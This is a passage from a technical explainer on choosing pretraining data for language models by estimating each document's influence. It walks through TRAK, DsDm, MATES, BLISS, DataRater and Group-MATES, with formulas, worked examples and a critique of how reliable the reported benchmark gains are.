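The regression may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs to produce accurate weights, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). That is feasible for small image classifiers but not for pretraining.

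A linear datamodel also assigns each example a fixed effect, whatever else is in the training set. If two near-identical copies of a useful page each get a good weight, the datamodel's prediction includes the benefit twice, though adding the second copy probably improves the trained model little.

### How TRAK estimates the weights

TRAK estimates influence from a handful of trained models. It replaces the neural network with a much simpler model that behaves like it near the end of training, then calculates influence for the simpler model.

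For a document z, let f(z; θ) be the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. TRAK approximates f by a straight line around the trained parameters:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*).

This approximation turns training the network into a logistic regression that uses each document's gradient as its input, where an ordinary one might use measurements like age or income. The loss surface of a logistic regression is bowl-shaped, and statisticians have long had a reliable formula for the effect of leaving out one data point.

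The regression still has as many inputs as the network has parameters, so TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which turns a list of, say, 125 million numbers into a list of 16,384. The formula uses only the inner products between gradients, which measure how far two gradients point in the same direction, and a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that the projection roughly preserves them.

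Write φ(t) for the projected gradient of the target example, φᵢ for that of training example i, and Φ for the matrix with all the training examples' projected gradients as its rows. The score of example i is

φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

The TRAK score has the same form as the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. At 16,384 numbers per gradient, ΦᵀΦ takes up about one gigabyte, compared with 62 petabytes for the Hessian. The last factor, 1 − pᵢ, makes the score small for text that the model already predicts well, since training on such text changes the model little. A positive score means the example raises the log-odds of the right answer, so its sign is the opposite of the example weight's effect on loss.

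Two training runs on the same data give somewhat different models because the random starting parameters and the order of the text differ. TRAK averages over several models to reduce the effect of this randomness.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict the results of real training runs. They trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset, five models per half, and measured how well the predicted ranking of the halves matched the actual one. TRAK did about as well as the full datamodel regression with over 100 times less computing on average, and the influence-function estimators did far worse. These tests covered image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model, BERT, but not pretraining.

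*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds a weakness in the projection. Compressing d numbers to k multiplies the scores of truly influential examples by about k/d, and with too much compression TRAK may no longer distinguish them from unrelated ones. DsDm compresses by about 7,600 to 1. Whether that is too much also depends on how strong the signal was before compression, but some signal must have survived, because training on the text that DsDm ranked lowest was clearly worse than training on random text.

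### From weights to a selection

DsDm scores each document by averaging its weights over all the target examples. The predicted average loss for a subset is a constant plus the sum of its documents' average weights. To minimize this loss with k documents, DsDm keeps the k with the lowest average weights.

In an invented example, the pool has four documents and the target set has two questions:

| Document | Weight for question 1 | Weight for question 2 | Average weight |
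|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| B | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.28 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.05 |

With k = 2, DsDm selects A and B, for a predicted change in average loss of −0.58. If question 1 were the only target, DsDm would select A and D, but D is predicted to raise the loss on question 2 so much that its average effect is the worst of the four.

There are only six ways to pick two documents out of four, so one could check them all. That is impossible with hundreds of millions of documents, but a list of that length is easy to sort, and for a linear datamodel sorting gives the exact best subset. However, DsDm cannot account for redundancy between documents. If A and B are near copies of each other, the real benefit of having both may be hardly more than −0.30, and A and C, with a predicted −0.40, would be the better pair.

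### The experiments

Engstrom and colleagues took their candidate pool from C4, the web corpus filtered by rules about punctuation and curly brackets. They joined the documents and cut the result into about 217 million chunks of 1,024 tokens, each roughly a page and a half of text. They then trained four proxy models with 125 million parameters, each on a random 38% of the pool, and computed a projected gradient for every chunk with every proxy. Most of the method's compute goes to those gradients.

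The first experiments selected data for one target at a time. The four targets were SQuAD, Jeopardy, LAMBADA and CS-Algorithms. Jeopardy is a set of trivia questions from the television show. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a book, and its passages were chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. CS-Algorithms contains small puzzles, such as whether a string of brackets is balanced. The team kept the questions used for selection separate from those used for testing.

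"DsDm: Model-Aware Dataset Selection with Datamodels" compared DsDm with random selection and with two methods that look for text resembling the target. One was a fastText classifier like the one OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's training data. The other, DSIR, picks text in which short word sequences are about as common as in the target set. For each target and method, the researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on 26 billion tokens and measured the log-probability it gave the right answers.

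DsDm did best on every target except LAMBADA, where the other methods matched it. Its models also performed about as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. On SQuAD and CS-Algorithms, training on text chosen for its similarity to the target worked no better than training on random text. Selecting a larger share of the pool reduced DsDm's lead, as one would expect if its highest-ranked chunks are the most useful.

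Developers seldom train a model for a single test, so the second experiment selected data for general ability. The target set was an equal mix of SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA, and the team evaluated the models on 15 other benchmarks. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on each selection, plus a 1.8-billion-parameter model on random data with twice the compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on DsDm's selection went through that data four times, so it used only about 3% of the pool, while the model trained on random data went through each chunk once. Repetition, if it mattered, probably put DsDm at a disadvantage.

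The table gives average accuracies in per cent. Each category has three benchmarks, and all models have 1.3 billion parameters except the one in the last column.

| Category | Random | DsDm | Classifier | DSIR | Random, double compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
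| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 |

DsDm's average matches that of the model trained with twice the compute, which is the basis for the claimed 2x compute multiplier. This multiplier is a rough estimate because it comes from comparing one pair of models rather than from fitted curves.

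The overall compute multiplier also hides how uneven DsDm's gains are. Reading comprehension and world knowledge account for all of its lead over random selection. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 15.6% on NewsQA, a test of questions about news articles, and from 3.7% to 7.1% on the trivia test TriviaQA, where random data with double the compute reached only 4.1%. On the other nine benchmarks taken together, DsDm was very slightly behind random selection. It scored 42.3% on HellaSwag, compared with 44.9% for random data and 50.1% for random data with double the compute, so a developer who cared mostly about tests like HellaSwag would have measured a multiplier below 1.

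The targets probably explain this pattern, since SQuAD is a reading test and Jeopardy is a knowledge test. The team tested this by selecting data for one target at a time and training 760-million-parameter models on it. Targeting SQuAD helped reading comprehension most, and targeting Jeopardy helped world knowledge most. Targeting LAMBADA alone led to worse world knowledge than random selection. Targeting all three together gave the best overall result.

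### What the selected text looks like

DsDm chose other strange text besides the garbled sofa advertisement for SQuAD. Another of its SQuAD choices resembled a dictionary entry for "adventurer" that turned into nonsense sentences such as "There can be adventurer soils." For Jeopardy, it selected a page that repeats "ireland's national flower photo" over and over, and a long jumble of actresses' names. For CS-Algorithms, one of its choices advertised riding lessons and bounce houses.

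Engstrom and colleagues partly explain the SQuAD results. They point out that many selected chunks do contain something like a question and an answer, though not in SQuAD's format: the advertisement includes a question about what kind of sofa the reader wants, and a dictionary entry is an answer to what a word means. They also compare the question-and-answer text that DsDm ranked lowest to mislabelled examples in a classification task, and suggest that some of DsDm's gain comes from avoiding that text.

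The examples for LAMBADA are harder to explain, because its passages come from books and contain a lot of dialogue. DsDm's lowest-ranked chunks for this target include amateur fiction full of dialogue, while its highest-ranked include a report on Chinese factory standards and a news story about flooding in Texas. DSIR selected amateur fiction for the same target, and its models did about as well as DsDm's. If such fiction were really the worst text for LAMBADA, DSIR should have done badly. The published excerpts are a few random draws from the top and bottom 0.01% of each ranking, so the two methods may have agreed more on the rest. Still, these examples suggest that DsDm's ranking is inaccurate in places, even when the resulting model is good.

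### Were the classifiers a fair comparison?

Engstrom and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that none of their baselines beat random selection. Besides the classifier and DSIR, these included semantic deduplication, which averaged 36.4%, the same as random selection. The classifier's result is surprising given DCLM's results, in which a classifier of the same basic kind was the best filter.

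Part of the classifier's poor result comes from the three symbolic problem-solving tests, on which no model got more than 14% right. Without them, the classifier averages 43.7%, random selection 43.2% and DSIR 43.1%, while DsDm still leads with 45.6%. Dropping tests after seeing the scores is not a sound way to rank methods, but the remaining scores give equally little evidence that the classifier helped or hurt the model in general.

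A more important reason is the choice of positive examples. For general training, the DsDm team used an equal mix of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, which closely resembles the GPT-3-style mix. In DCLM's comparison, classifiers with positives of this kind did worse than no classifier, and only the version with instructions and simple explanations worked. The two sets of results therefore agree that this kind of classifier is weak. DsDm appeared a few months before DCLM, so the team could hardly have known which positives would work.

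The pool probably matters less. C4 had already been filtered by rules, which left the classifier less junk to remove, but the text that DCLM's classifier worked on had been filtered too. The chunks may matter more. DsDm joined documents before cutting them up, so one chunk can hold the end of a recipe and the start of a press release, and the classifier gave both a single score. DCLM's classifier scores whole documents. DsDm's selection rule was also partly random, to keep the text varied. A chunk with a score of 0.9 had about a 32% chance of selection, and one with a score of 0.5 had less than 1%.

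To test whether DsDm did better only because it had better targets, Engstrom and colleagues gave the classifier and DSIR the same mix of SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA, then trained 760-million-parameter models on the data each selected. Neither method beat random selection. Because every method used the same information about the goal, this control is the paper's best evidence that estimating influence adds something that matching text does not.

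The control does not show that classifiers in general are no better than random. Good targets for an attribution method can be poor positives for a classifier. DsDm uses a SQuAD question only to measure whether the model can answer it, whereas a classifier looks for text that resembles it. SQuAD examples put a Wikipedia paragraph under the label "Context" and follow it with a labelled question and answer, and Jeopardy examples are single trivia clues with a category in capitals. Few web pages look like either, and the ones that come closest may not be very instructive. DCLM used about 200,000 positives, mostly longer explanations in ordinary prose, while DsDm's mix had fewer than 27,000 target examples. The control was also run at only one model size.

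In later comparisons, filters could beat random selection, including in tests set up for attribution. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for attribution methods that includes choosing pretraining data with LAMBADA as the target. Every method it tested beat random selection, and a classifier for educational value was among the best. That classifier did better than Grad-Sim, a compute-intensive method that scores documents by how similar their gradients are to the target's. Grad-Sim is cruder than TRAK, so we can't infer from this result how DsDm would have performed. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) tested several methods on RefinedWeb text and describes DCLM's classifier as the strongest existing method.

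*Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) offers some support for using traditional positive examples. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and old books gave better results than random selection. However, the study was small, and its pool was part of the Pile, which contains Wikipedia and those same books, so the selection may have succeeded largely by finding them.

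DsDm's 2x multiplier is therefore relative to random C4 text. The team never compared DsDm with a classifier trained on good positive examples, so it is unknown how much of the two-point gain such a classifier would have achieved alone.

### Later work on DsDm and better estimators

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), two of whom were on the original team, repeated part of the experiment on other data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they used DsDm to select from the text that MosaicML had assembled for its MPT models, and trained 760-million-parameter models on the result. DsDm again did much better than random selection on both of their tests, SQuAD and LAMBADA, so the original result is unlikely to have been a quirk of C4. However, random selection was again the only baseline, and both tests were also the targets used to select the data.

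Using a smaller proxy model did not reduce the gain until training the proxy took only a quarter as much compute as training the large model. Selecting text with even the smallest proxy tested, which had 125 million parameters, worked better than selecting it at random.

The same paper shows that TRAK's estimates are rough. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was at most about 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Selection can still work with estimates this weak because it requires less accuracy than prediction does. DsDm averages over thousands of target examples and keeps millions of chunks, so many of the individual errors should cancel out. The model benefits as long as the chunks with good scores are somewhat better on average. A more accurate estimator could presumably do better.

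*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly, without a Hessian, by differentiating through the training run. It starts from the final model's loss and works backwards through every update, adding up what each training example contributed. Storing every intermediate version of the model would take far too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest.

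To test their method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained and compared the new loss with the prediction. For a small image classifier the correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The comparison puts the older methods at some disadvantage, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed and predicted the behaviour of one particular model, whereas TRAK predicts the average over many runs. But the gap is so large that DsDm's scores could almost certainly have been much more accurate.

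It is less clear that exact influence would lead to a much better selection. An influence function extrapolates linearly from the model trained on all the data, and MAGIC's accuracy already falls when the researchers remove 20% of the examples instead of 1%. DsDm removed about 97% of the pool in its main experiment. With so much removed, a document's effect may depend heavily on which others remain, and a fixed score per document cannot capture that.

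Compute is a further obstacle, though a smaller one for data selection than for other uses. MAGIC requires a separate calculation for each quantity it is used to explain, and each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Tracing the predictions for 1,000 test questions separately therefore takes 1,000 calculations. Data selection only requires the effect on one quantity, the average loss over the target set.

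Taking many small steps is one way around the extrapolation problem. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use exact gradients of this kind to adjust the selection, retrain the model, and recalculate the gradients for the new selection. On the smallest track of DataComp, a competition in choosing images and captions for training, the method's improvement was twice that of the previous leader. It also chose instruction data for Gemma-2B that worked better than the full set or the data chosen by earlier selection methods. The method required changes to ordinary training procedures, whose gradients were often infinite or useless. The paper doesn't test data selection for language model pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a better estimator would increase DsDm's 2x.

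*BLISS* (2025) and *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) both use LAMBADA to guide their data selection and cite DsDm as a precedent. LAMBADA is a strange choice to copy, because it was the only target in DsDm for which choosing text similar to the target worked as well as estimating influence. Selecting for LAMBADA alone also made models worse at world knowledge than random selection did.

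## Measuring influence during training: MATES

DsDm scores each chunk of text once, before the main training run. MATES (model-aware data selection with data influence models) measures influence repeatedly during training and updates the selection each time. In its main test, MATES beat random selection from C4 by about one point of average accuracy. That gain is probably real, but its lead over the best alternatives in the same test is small enough to be due to chance.

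### Why a document's usefulness changes

A document's influence depends on its own gradient and that of the target examples, and both change as the model's parameters change. A page about why water boils sooner on a mountain stops being useful once the model predicts such explanations well, because the page's gradient is then close to zero. By contrast, a model probably learns little from a mathematical proof before it can form an English sentence, but the proof may be valuable later.

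A score fixed in advance misses both kinds of change. Repeated measurement can also detect some of the redundancy that DsDm misses, because once the model has trained on one of two near-identical pages, the measured influence of the other should fall.

In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) ranked 80,000 random chunks of C4 by influence at several points in the training of a 1-billion-parameter model. A blog's retelling of David and Jonathan ranked first after 10,000 training steps but only about 6,400th by step 20,000. A Wikipedia passage on college football fell from second place at step 20,000 to about 23,000th at step 30,000, and a text on telescopic forklift training was near the top at step 40,000. The paper suggests that the model benefits first from simple stories, then from facts and later from obscure knowledge, but a handful of examples can't establish that. A chunk picked for its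 top rank at one point would probably rank lower at another even if the scores changed only by chance. The David story was also still in the top tenth after its fall.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied the question more systematically. They used 18 training runs from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved versions of each run, and its offshoot PolyPythia. Their measure has no target set. It records how far each example moves the model towards the parameters it has at the end of training. If θₜ are the parameters before an update Δ, and θ* are the final parameters, the update's contribution is

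‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − (θₜ + Δ)‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θₜ) − ‖Δ‖²,

which is the reduction in squared distance to the end point.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, text about science and computers made up much of the 5% of examples that contributed least during the first half of training. Later, this group contained less of that text and more literature. Text that is hard to predict contributed most in the middle of training, when the hardest fifth of examples accounted for about 25% of the total contribution. For most of the first half of training, at most about 1% of examples pushed the model away from its final parameters. Near the end, 8–10% did.

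This pattern wasn't uniform across models. In the two smallest models, the share of scientific and computing text among the lowest contributors rose towards the end. When Nishida and colleagues measured influence on the loss for particular subjects, which is closer to what selection methods use, the shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear. They also didn't retrain any model with the data in a different order. Their results support the claim that influence changes during training, but are a weak basis for deciding when to use which documents. According to Nishida and colleagues, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025) found a similar change with a mathematical target set, with general web text contributing more early in training than later.

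### How MATES works

The model first trains on random text for 10,000 steps, since influence measured on an untrained model would mean little. The next stage is one-step probing. Starting from the current model, the researchers take a single training step on one held-out chunk of text and measure how the loss on the target set changes. The chunk's score is

s(x) = L(T; θ) − L(T; θ′),

where T is the target set, θ the current parameters and θ′ the parameters after the step on x. If the target loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is +0.002 and the chunk helps. If the loss rises to 2.503, the score is −0.003. Every probe starts again from the same θ. The target set consists of 1,024 examples from LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word.

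One-step probing is closely related to influence functions. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the step is θ′ = θ − η∇L(x; θ), and therefore

s(x) ≈ η ∇L(T; θ)ᵀ ∇L(x; θ).

This is the influence formula with the learning rate in place of the inverse Hessian. Probing needs no Hessian or random projection and doesn't assume training has reached a minimum. But it measures only the immediate effect of a chunk. If a page helps only once the model has also learned from related pages, its score may be close to zero.

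Probing takes about 2.5 seconds per chunk on one GPU for the 1-billion-parameter model. Each stage of training selects from roughly 26 million chunks, so probing them all would take one GPU about two years. Yu and colleagues probed 80,000 chunks the first time and 20,000 at each later stage. They then trained BERT-base, a small language model, to predict the scores from the text, and used it to score the whole pool.

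This set-up resembles FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which predicts Llama's rating of a page. Both models score the pool using only the text. The main difference is that FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama's ratings, while the MATES model was trained on measured changes in loss.

The final step is to sample from the scored pool with a technique called Gumbel-Top-k. It adds a random number to each predicted score and keeps the 20% of chunks with the highest totals. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the procedure equivalent to drawing chunks one by one, without putting any back, with probabilities proportional to

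exp(score / τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the selection is. At τ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, a chunk that scores 1 point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked on any draw. At τ = 0, the method keeps the highest-scoring 20%. In a test covering the last 10,000 training steps of the 410M model, average accuracy was 45.8% with τ = 1, 45.2% with τ = 0 and 45.0% with τ = 2. Yu and colleagues attribute the better result at τ = 1 to a balance between quality and variety, though the differences are small.

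The model trains on the selected text for 10,000 steps, then the cycle of probing, prediction and sampling starts again. A full run has 50,000 steps, 40,000 of which use selected text. Repeating the cycle every 5,000 or 2,500 steps instead made almost no difference.

MATES still assumes that the effects of different chunks are additive. It tested this by probing batches of 16 chunks and using a regression, as in datamodels, to estimate each chunk's contribution. The resulting scores agreed with those from probing single chunks. This test covers interactions within one training step, but not those that build up over thousands of steps.

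Yu and colleagues also tested whether the updates help. They trained BERT to predict influence from measurements at a single point, after either 10,000 or 50,000 steps, and compared its predictions with influence measured throughout the MATES run. The correlation was always below 0.5, compared with about 0.7 at step 40,000 for the regularly updated version. Text selected with the fixed predictions also gave lower accuracy, especially early in training. However, the fixed predictions came from a model trained on random text, so some of the gap may reflect the difference in training text rather than the timing of the measurements.

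### Results on C4

The team trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of C4 and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Selection method | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| DSIR | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| LESS | 44.6 | not tested |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| Semantic deduplication | 45.2 | 47.1 |
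| MATES | 45.8 | 47.5 |

LESS scores text by how closely its gradient matches the target's, and QuRating uses a model that learned GPT-3.5's judgments of educational value. MATES performed best at both model sizes. At 1B parameters, it matched the final accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total compute, including the compute spent on selection, a compute multiplier of about 2.3.

The paper's main claim is that MATES doubles the gain of QuRating, which it calls the best previous method. At 1B, however, semantic deduplication, which uses neither a target set nor a measure of quality, did slightly better than QuRating. It gained 0.7 points over random selection, while MATES gained 1.1, about 1.6 times as much.

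DsDm's small gains here don't establish whether measuring influence during training works better than measuring it beforehand. Yu and colleagues ran DsDm with only LAMBADA as the target, the one target where it had no advantage over text matching in its original tests. They also computed DsDm's scores with an existing pretrained model, whereas Engstrom and colleagues had trained proxies on the candidate pool.

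In a separate test, the team took the 410M model at step 40,000 and finished training it with 200 steps on text selected by different methods. Directly probed influence gave 45.6%, BERT's predictions 45.4% and DsDm 44.8%. BERT's errors may lower the score only slightly, but the 0.2-point difference is too small to be sure.

The team defends LAMBADA as a target on the grounds that accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of the other benchmarks over the course of training. ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, correlated less with that average even though both are part of it.

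### How firm are the gains?

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so luck affects every score. The MATES paper gives an error of about 1.4 points for most of the averages, more than any of the gains in the table. But that figure is roughly the typical error on a single task, and much of the luck cancels out over nine tasks. If the task errors e₁ to e₉ are independent, the error of the average is

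(1/9) √(e₁² + … + e₉²),

which is about 0.45 points for the 410M models. The difference between two models then has an error of about 0.63 points, or somewhat less because both answer the same questions. At 410M, MATES's lead over random selection is twice this error. Its 0.6-point lead over QuRating and semantic deduplication is about the same size as the error.

This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues report one result per method and size, but training the same model again with a new random seed would give a slightly different score. Three papers from 2026 give an idea of how different:

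- *ReScraper* (2026), which is about cleaning web pages, trained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two corpora. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.39 points of Core score.
- *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used three seeds per setting. With randomly selected text, the standard deviation was 0.41 or 0.56 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, depending on the dataset, and below 0.1 for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. Drawing a different random sample of FineWeb-Edu also changed the scores, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.45 points at the two sizes.
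- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports baseline averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds.

If single runs vary by about 0.4 points, the difference between two runs varies by nearly 0.6. Again, MATES's lead over random selection at 410M is clearly larger than this noise, but its lead over QuRating is not.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose architecture MATES uses. Scores were mostly consistent across runs, but two of the ten had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusual accuracies.

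The same study found that models of this size do no better than guessing on several benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, LogiQA and WinoGrande, three of the nine used to evaluate MATES. WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, showed the largest gain at 410M, from 50.6% to 52.7%. But leaving out all three raises MATES's average gain over random selection from 1.3 points to 1.6, so they don't explain its success. MATES also beat random selection on eight of the nine tasks at 410M and on all nine at 1B, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

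MATES does not include DCLM's fastText filter, the best low-compute alternative known in 2024, in its comparison. The two papers came out in the same month. QuRating is the nearest substitute in the comparison, since it also favours educational text. DCLM's classifier added 2.7 points at a similar model size, but that gain isn't directly comparable with MATES's one point because it is in Core score, measured on different tasks and with a different data pool.

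### BLISS

BLISS, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, changes two things about MATES. It avoids BERT, whose pretraining brings in knowledge from outside the experiment, and it tries to capture the effect of text over many training steps instead of one. It uses two small models trained from scratch: a score model that gives each chunk a weight, and a proxy model that stands in for the large model.

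BLISS solves two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the proxy trains on the weighted text, where chunk i has the weight

Pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ),

and hᵢ is its score. An extra term in the loss keeps the proxy's predictions close to the large model's. In the outer problem, the score model changes its weights to reduce the trained proxy's loss on LAMBADA. The gradient for this includes an inverse Hessian, which BLISS approximates with three steps of gradient descent. After 3,000 rounds of such updates, the score model ranks the pool, and the large model trains on the top 20% for 10,000 steps.

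The proxy takes one step between updates of the score model in the 410M experiment and five in the 1B experiment, although in theory it would train to completion for each setting of the weights. It keeps changing as these steps accumulate, but the difference from MATES's one-step probe is smaller than the theory suggests.

BLISS averaged 45.9% at 410M and 47.9% at 1B, on the same nine benchmarks and with the same amount of C4 text as MATES. *BLISS* re-evaluated MATES's published 410M model, which scored 45.7%, and took the other baselines from the MATES paper. The leads over MATES are 0.2 and 0.4 points, both within the noise. At 1B, the paper also reports that BLISS reached MATES's accuracy 1.7 times faster. The lead on HellaSwag, 47.8% to 45.3%, is more reliable because that test has many questions and an error of about 0.5 points. Again, the baselines did not include DCLM's filter.

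BLISS's largest reported lead over MATES is 1.4 points, for a 2.8-billion-parameter model after three rounds of training. Both methods used only random text in the first round, and the MATES model was already 0.7 points ahead after it. BLISS's text may therefore have been better than the final scores suggest, but the early gap also shows how much two runs on random text can differ. In a smaller test with a LLaMA model, both methods started at 43.1%, and BLISS finished 0.6 points ahead.

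### DataRater

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, also train a small model to score text, but they train it using exact gradients computed through a few steps of language-model training. A 50-million-parameter rater weights the texts in each batch, and a 400-million-parameter language model takes two training steps on the weighted batches. They then measure the language model's loss on held-out text and differentiate it back through both steps to find how the ratings should change. Differentiating through up to eight steps gave very similar results.

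DataRater's held-out text comes from the same dataset as its training text, so the method selects text that helps a model learn the whole dataset faster. MATES and BLISS instead select text that helps a model on LAMBADA.

DataRater gives each text one fixed rating. Its developers trained it with eight language models and restarted them periodically, so the rating reflects a text's value over several stages of training. In a side experiment, they gave the rater information about the language model's current state. The weights the rater gave to different sources then changed during training, which agrees with the evidence from MATES. The paper doesn't report whether the extra information improved the final model.

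The only baseline was the unfiltered dataset. The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter models, without and with DataRater. The last column is the average over HellaSwag and the four other benchmarks in the paper.

| Dataset | Discarded | Loss on held-out text | HellaSwag (%) | Five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08 → 2.03 | 41.5 → 46.2 | 45.6 → 47.7 |
| C4 without its cleaning rules | 50% | 1.64 → 1.59 | 35.0 → 36.9 | 41.9 → 42.4 |
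| C4 | 10% | 2.64 → 2.63 | 50.3 → 50.8 | 48.1 → 48.9 |

DataRater matched the baseline with up to 46.6% less compute, a multiplier of nearly 1.9, not counting the compute used to train the rater. The large savings came on the Pile and on uncleaned C4. On ordinary C4, the loss hardly changed, and the model became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

Calian and colleagues don't compare DataRater with the simple hand-written rules used to clean C4, but their results allow it, because all the 1B models trained on the same number of tokens. Without DataRater, the model trained on cleaned C4 averaged 6.2 points more on the benchmarks than the one trained on uncleaned C4. Applying DataRater to uncleaned C4 added only 0.5 points, about a twelfth as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DataRater, because its goal was to predict uncleaned web text, clutter included, and a cleaner target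 set might have led to a better selection.

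## What influence scores add to data that is already filtered

Most attribution results so far came from C4 or less carefully cleaned text, where a good classifier might have produced much of the same gain. The most direct evidence of what attribution adds after such a classifier comes from Group-MATES, which selects from text that has already passed DCLM's classifier. It raised the Core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by about 1.2 points, less than half of what the classifier had added to rule-based filtering. Two other projects, OPUS and DATE-LM, compared attribution with filters directly. OPUS beat the filters, though its largest leads depend heavily on one very small test. In DATE-LM, a classifier for educational value did about as well as the attribution methods, or better.

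### Why single influences do not add up

In the earlier example with four documents, DsDm selected A and B, but A and C would be the better pair if A and B were near-duplicates. Suppose training on A alone lowers the target loss by 0.30, and training on both A and B lowers it by 0.32. Once the model has trained on A, adding B lowers the loss by only another 0.02, while adding C still lowers it by 0.10.

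Curvature explains where B's value went. Write u_A and u_B for the parameter changes that come from training on A and on B, g for the gradient of the target loss, and H for its Hessian. To a second-order approximation, training on both documents changes the target loss by

(gᵀu_A + ½ u_AᵀHu_A) + (gᵀu_B + ½ u_BᵀHu_B) + u_AᵀHu_B.

The two brackets contain the documents' separate effects. The last term is their interaction, which a method that scores documents one at a time omits.

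A model with one parameter, θ, shows the size of the problem. Suppose the target loss is θ²/2 and θ starts at 1, so the loss starts at 0.5. Two copies of the same page would each move θ by −0.6. Either copy alone brings θ to 0.4 and the loss to 0.08, a fall of 0.42. Both together bring θ to −0.2 and the loss to 0.02, a fall of 0.48. Adding the two separate falls gives 0.84, and the difference of 0.36 is the interaction term.

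When the interaction is positive, as here, the documents partly cancel each other's benefit. When it is negative, they amplify each other, so their combined benefit is greater than the sum of their separate benefits. In one amplifying pair that the Group-MATES researchers found, one document defines the greatest common divisor and the other uses it to solve an equation in whole numbers. In one cancelling pair, both passages are about schooling, but one stresses the role of parents and the other the role of teachers.

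Curvature has little effect over one small training step, which may be why MATES's single-step test found almost no interaction between chunks.

### How Group-MATES picks a group

*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends MATES to account for these interactions. Two of MATES's three developers worked on the paper.

Picking the most helpful document, then measuring all the remaining ones again before each further pick, would take far too many measurements with millions of documents. Group-MATES therefore measures a sample and trains a small model to predict the rest, as MATES does. Unlike those in MATES, its measurements follow stretches of training, so they record how much a text helps after the model has trained on certain others.

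The small model starts as BGE-base, an embedding model, and turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. It predicts a text's own influence as a weighted sum of those numbers, and the relationship between two texts as the cosine similarity of their vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive relationship with text already selected lowers a candidate's predicted influence, and a negative one raises it. Because the researchers train the vectors to predict measured influence, two texts can have similar vectors without sharing a topic, if training on one makes the other less useful.

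Group-MATES learned from 80,000 measurements of this kind. Its target set was only 128 examples from FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. The first measurements contained few extreme cases, so the researchers used the partly trained model to look for texts and pairs with unusually large effects, measured those, and trained it again. One such round raised the correlation between predicted and measured influence by up to 0.2, and a second round added little.

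Comparing every pair in the pool would still be too much work, since 20 million texts form about 200 trillion pairs. Group-MATES sorts the texts into 10,000 clusters according to their predicted relationships and then selects within each cluster separately. If the clusters are equal, each holds 2,000 texts, and the number of pairs falls to about 20 billion. Ignoring pairs from different clusters loses little, because their predicted relationships are mostly close to zero.

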